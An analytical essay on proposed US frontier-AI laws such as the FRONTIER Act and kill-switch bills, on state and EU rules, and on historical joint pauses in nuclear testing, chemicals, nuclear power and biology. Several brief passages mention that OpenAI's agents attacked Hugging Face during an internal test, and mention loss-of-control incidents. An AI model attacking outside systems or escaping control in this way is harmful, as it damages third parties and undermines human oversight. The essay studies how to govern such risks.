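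The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give larger companies more duties. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had more than $50 million in revenue, would have to publish a safety policy, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. One that had spent at least $10 billion, and had more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would see unredacted records, assess internal use as well as release, and report at least every six months.

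If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

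The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These thresholds are far below those in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, so the government could stop OpenAI when the company's policy might not require it to.

The word "imminent" makes the power much narrower. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, but the secretary could halt a model only over a present or impending catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, similarly says that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. Recursive self-improvement might become dangerous gradually over several generations of models, and the secretary would have trouble showing which generation made catastrophe imminent.

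The bill is also designed to stop one company at a time. If a single developer's model failed, its rivals could continue, so the government's order would put that developer at a competitive disadvantage. To create a joint pause, the secretary would have to make a separate finding about each developer's models. The bill lets the secretary suspend work until specified safeguards are in place, so each developer could receive the same conditions for resuming.

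Fines for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million for one violation that lasted 90 days. The maximum daily fine for one violation would be only about a tenth of what Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI for computing power will cost at full capacity, which is roughly $100 million a day. The threat of criminal charges for wilful violations would probably deter executives more.

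#### The bill's chances

The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

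Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so if every member voted, a united Democratic party would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects some opportunities for bipartisan cooperation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

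Other proposals differ mainly in what they would stop:

- In September, Senate negotiators were considering a requirement that developers take reasonable precautions, and a power for the government to block the release of unsafe models, with a role for federal courts.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident.
- Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level AI department, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

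The Kill Switch Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have applied to that attack. The act covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

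### What state and European laws could add

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law lets officials halt a training run. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related frontier safety law.

These laws could still help companies keep a promise to pause. In California, a company that wrote a stopping rule into its published policy and then ignored it would break state law. If every leading developer published the same rule, California could punish any that broke it, although the companies would have to adopt the rule without violating competition law.

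The weakness of this approach is that a company can rewrite its policy. California requires companies to publish a justification for major changes, as the FRONTIER Act would, but a company that could no longer afford to stay paused could easily write one. California's fines of up to $1 million per violation are also small for companies of this size. A stopping rule would be more secure if the law required companies to give several months' notice before weakening it.

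The European Union can restrict a model but has little power over its training abroad. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

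The EU could put real pressure on a company that broke an agreement not to release a model, because losing European customers would be expensive. It could do much less about a company that trained a model in the United States and used it only there. The EU might close its market to a dangerous model while the company used that model to build its successor.

### Whether governments should have this power

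#### Regulatory capture

Critics suspect that large AI companies want safety rules because start-ups could not afford to comply. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The Next Web notes that this motive is unproven. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the concern by applying its most expensive duties only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion. A small developer could still receive an emergency order, but only if it had trained a very large model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

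A bigger danger is that the companies will weaken the standard. Under the Accord, they hire the auditors and adopt the standards themselves. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence, and federal investigators would report on it every year. But developers would still choose their verifiers. Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, although they could lose their licences if models they had approved proved unsafe. Letting the government assign verifiers would be a simple way to reduce the companies' influence.

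#### Outdated rules and inexperienced officials

A law could also lock in a poor standard. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had already "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House AI task force. The FRONTIER Act leaves most technical details to a new under secretary of commerce, who would review the requirements every year and could revoke the licences of verifiers with outdated methods.

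The main exception is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the under secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, equally capable models will take less compute to train, so the law would gradually stop covering models as capable as those it covers now. Allowing the under secretary to lower the threshold would fix this.

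Officials may also lack the expertise to judge frontier models. Trump has said it is "very hard" for outsiders to examine models because they are so complex. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. However, American and British government testers have measured the abilities of several models, and METR learned a lot once Anthropic gave it access. Licensed verifiers would supply some of the expertise a new government office lacked.

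Lack of time may be a bigger problem than lack of expertise. After a provisional order, the commerce secretary would have 45 days to establish that a catastrophe was imminent. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report took longer than that to appear. The government would need verifiers inside each company and an agreed test before an emergency began.

#### Misuse of the power to halt

A president could use the power to halt AI development to punish a company that had criticised the government or to help a friendly competitor. This risk is serious, especially under the FRONTIER Act, because a single presidential appointee would issue the orders. But the administration has already held back Anthropic and OpenAI models without a dedicated law. The bill would require written reasons, short time limits, reports to Congress and court review. It would also make this procedure the only way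 for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not rule out abuse, since an administration could still claim a different reason, such as export control.

An official could also misuse the power by refusing to act. The secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to, even after a verifier's warning. This is perhaps the more likely failure under a president who considers the danger a hoax.

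#### Federal law and stronger state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies would have one set of rules, but states could not fill the gaps if federal enforcement were weak. Some Republicans object to federal preemption, including Representative Chip Roy, who called it a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

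A joint pause would gain more from a federal power to stop training than it would lose from giving up today's state laws, provided the federal government was willing to use that power. But Congress could create the power and keep the state laws too. On 19 November Trahan proposed a revision under which federal law would set only a minimum and stronger state laws would survive, but no bill text had followed a week later. Under that revision, the strictest state's rules could shape what a developer built for the whole country, because developers cannot train a separate model for each state.

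## What earlier joint restraints achieved

Rivals have agreed to restrain themselves before, sometimes with government backing and sometimes through voluntary promises alone. Nuclear powers stopped testing weapons, biologists postponed risky experiments, chemical companies adopted a common safety programme, and nuclear plant owners let their peers inspect them. Only the first two were pauses. The chemical and nuclear companies kept operating under shared rules, so their experience is better evidence about whether competitors keep to a standard than about whether they would stop work.

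| Restraint | Shared standard | Who checked | State backing | Gain from defecting | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | No tests | Each state, with its own detectors | Governments' statements, but no treaty | Better warheads | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No tests in the air, under water or in space | Each state, with its own detectors | Treaty | Cheaper tests than underground | Still in force |
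| Responsible Care, from 1989 | Codes of practice without emission limits | Companies themselves; outside auditors from 2005 | None | Lower costs with the same reputation | Continues |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, from 1979 | Detailed criteria for running reactors | Visiting teams of staff and peers | A regulator that can close plants | Small, because regulators limited revenue | Continues |
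| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Named types of experiment put off | Nobody | None until 1976 | Being first to a discovery | Safety rules replaced it |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | No new money for experiments likely to make three viruses more dangerous | The funding agency | Government withheld grants | Being first to a discovery | Case-by-case review replaced it |

### Nuclear tests

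In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to nuclear tests, which put pressure on the United States to follow. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to assess whether a ban could be monitored. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the next day President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries then hurried through some last tests before talks opened on 31 October.

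The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated over inspections, but they never agreed on any. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors because instruments could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union feared that spying might expose its vastly exaggerated claims about its weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Companies that are behind in AI might refuse evaluators for the same reason.

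The two sides also disagreed about how many inspections to allow each year. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20, enough to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union would accept about three. If five of 100 tremors had been hidden tests, and inspectors had chosen sites at random and recognised any test they visited, 20 inspections would have had a 68% chance of finding at least one test, and three would have had a 14% chance. Intelligence about the most likely sites could have improved these odds.

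The US Air Force made it harder to agree on a nuclear test ban by overestimating how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The error made tests seem easier to hide, and the Air Force's work was so highly classified that nobody found it for several years. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report could hide mistakes in the same way.

The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The United States began testing underground two weeks later and in the atmosphere the following spring. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, compared with the 231 atmospheric tests that they and Britain had carried out in the six years to 1958. The moratorium had therefore probably only postponed some of the tests. An AI company that spent a pause preparing its next training run could catch up in the same way.

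It is debatable whether the Soviet Union broke an agreement. Eisenhower had offered to stop testing for one year, and in December 1959 he said the United States was free to resume once it had given notice. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb two months later. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American defence research organisation CNA, counts the moratorium as a partial success that then failed. That seems fair, because the moratorium stopped three countries' tests for almost three years without inspections.

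In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Their treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each country could detect from outside the others' territory, but allowed them underground. It still required political bargaining in the United States, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on conditions that included better American monitoring.

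Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric testing, but say it also helped the arms race by making underground tests routine. Underground explosions sometimes released radioactive gas that crossed borders, and the two governments had an understanding not to criticise each other publicly over possible breaches, according to the National Security Archive (2013). France and China never signed. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France carried out 50 in the South Pacific.

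### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies created Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The main trade association required every member to adopt the programme, which had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much, and each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

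A company could gain by joining and then doing little. It would avoid the cost of cleaner production, and outsiders would find it harder to tell it apart from members that were making an effort. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this happened at 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the pollution figures that American plants must report to the government. There were 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

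King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 11, measured in pounds of arsenic. They then compared each plant's score with the score expected for its size and part of the industry. If similar plants typically scored 8, this one was dirtier than expected, and they could track whether the gap narrowed from year to year.

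Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. This second estimate was based only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that the programme made members worse. They are more confident that it did not make members improve faster than non-members.

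Comparing members with non-members may understate the programme's benefit for two reasons. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The programme may also have led non-members to improve by drawing attention to them. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, and the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

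Economists who later studied the years 1988 to 2001 estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants but had between 0.7 and 3 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. One possible reason is that an accident damages the company's own plant, while neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. A voluntary AI standard might similarly do more to prevent failures that cost the developer money than failures that mainly harm other people.

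#### After outside certification

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says the industry at first resisted the study's findings but then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and created a way to discipline members. He thought his later research suggested these changes had helped.

Other economists found no such improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' and non-members' plants, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification, which became compulsory from 2005, had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found that certification did not significantly affect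 the frequency or severity of accidents.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked companies' management systems. An early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that a company had to show it had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress towards them, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. The White House Accord has the same weakness, because its auditors will check controls against standards that each AI company writes for itself. An auditor might find nothing wrong with a company's controls while the company's models were becoming more dangerous.

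### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every American company that operates a nuclear plant is a member. INPO sends teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, to inspect how each plant operates. In January 2026 it had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

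The nuclear companies had a strong reason to police one another. Electricity can come from other sources, so one serious accident might lead the public to reject nuclear power altogether. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a chief executive who told his colleagues at the time that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The blogger Jack Devanney adds that the companies also had a financial reason, because American law makes all plant owners share the cost of an accident at any one plant.

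Cutting corners also brought plant owners little reward because, as Taylor and Wolak point out, government agencies regulated the plants' revenue. Safety could even save money by preventing emergency shutdowns. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from a simple one costs roughly $10 million.

INPO keeps its reports confidential, which makes it easier for plants to be frank. If a plant does not improve after a bad report, INPO takes the matter to the company's board. Its pressure can lead to a shutdown, and its ratings affect insurance premiums, according to slides published by CSIS, a research organisation in Washington. INPO is also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown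 in one of those cases.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits this system with transforming nuclear safety. The United States has had no major reactor accident since Three Mile Island. Plants became more reliable, producing almost 91% of their maximum possible output in 2010, up from less than 50% in the early 1970s. But output was already rising before INPO existed, and every owner joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. Nobody can say with much confidence how much of the improvement came from INPO, the NRC or the owners' growing experience.

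The arrangement may not last as new competitors enter the industry. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, though several others were considering it. The head of the NRC has justified plans for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Cutting government inspections because peer inspection works may weaken the regulatory threat that made it effective.

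### Pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Nobody inspected laboratories, but scientists appear to have kept to the moratorium. A scientist who broke it to make a discovery first would have had to publish to get the credit, which would have revealed the breach.

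The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that increased with the risk. For some experiments they required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded. OpenAI wants something close to this for AI, but the biologists could say fairly precisely which experiments were risky and what would contain them.

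Cooperation soon became harder. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified for such work. They destroyed the results and started again. By then companies had begun to see how valuable the technology could be.

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a model of responsible research. Critics, including the historian Susan Wright, argue that the scientists narrowed the debate to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and wider public concerns, and kept control of the decisions. The feared accidents did not happen, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was smaller than scientists had thought. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years.

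The US government imposed the second pause itself. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that researchers could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such projects case by case before funding them.

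Withholding money was simple to enforce, but it did not bind anyone with private or foreign funding. Scientists still dispute whether the pause covered the right work. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, critics argued that partly American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan should have fallen within the pause's definition. The NIH said it did not. An AI pause that covered "similar" models could produce the same dispute, with far more money at stake.

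### Where AI companies differ

Training an AI model is more like an underground nuclear test than an atmospheric one, because a company can do it inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Other countries can detect the traces of an atmospheric test, but in 1963 governments could not agree how to verify a ban on underground tests. The closest AI equivalent of an atmospheric test is a public release, which everyone can see. A treaty that banned only releases would be easy to check, but companies could keep training models and using them internally, just as the superpowers moved their tests underground.

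Most of these arrangements also took longer to build than AI companies may have. The test ban talks took almost five years to produce a limited treaty. Responsible Care ran for about 16 years before outside certification began. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Even the seven months between Berg's letter and the Asilomar conference would use up most or all of the lead that independent estimates give American AI developers.

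*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues from the experience of nuclear power and aviation that voluntary industry bodies can do important work on AI safety. Sharing information about accidents and good practice is probably the easiest part to copy. The inspections run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would be much harder to copy, because AI companies compete on their technical methods, while nuclear plants rarely take customers from each other by running their reactors better. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see methods worth billions of dollars to OpenAI, and the visit could raise problems under competition law. AI companies would therefore need inspectors from outside the industry, and they have begun to admit this.

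The commercial stakes are also far higher than they were for the biologists of 1974, who competed mainly for scientific credit. An AI company that broke a pause could win customers, investment and perhaps a lasting technical lead without having to publish anything.

An incident at one AI company does not yet threaten the others in the way that an accident at one nuclear company threatened the whole nuclear industry. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models, and customers who lost confidence in OpenAI could have switched to one of them. A much worse incident might turn the public against the whole AI industry. Governments could create some of this shared risk before then by making all frontier developers help pay the damages when one of them causes a catastrophe. Each company would then have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, though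 the payments would have to be large compared with the gains from winning the race.
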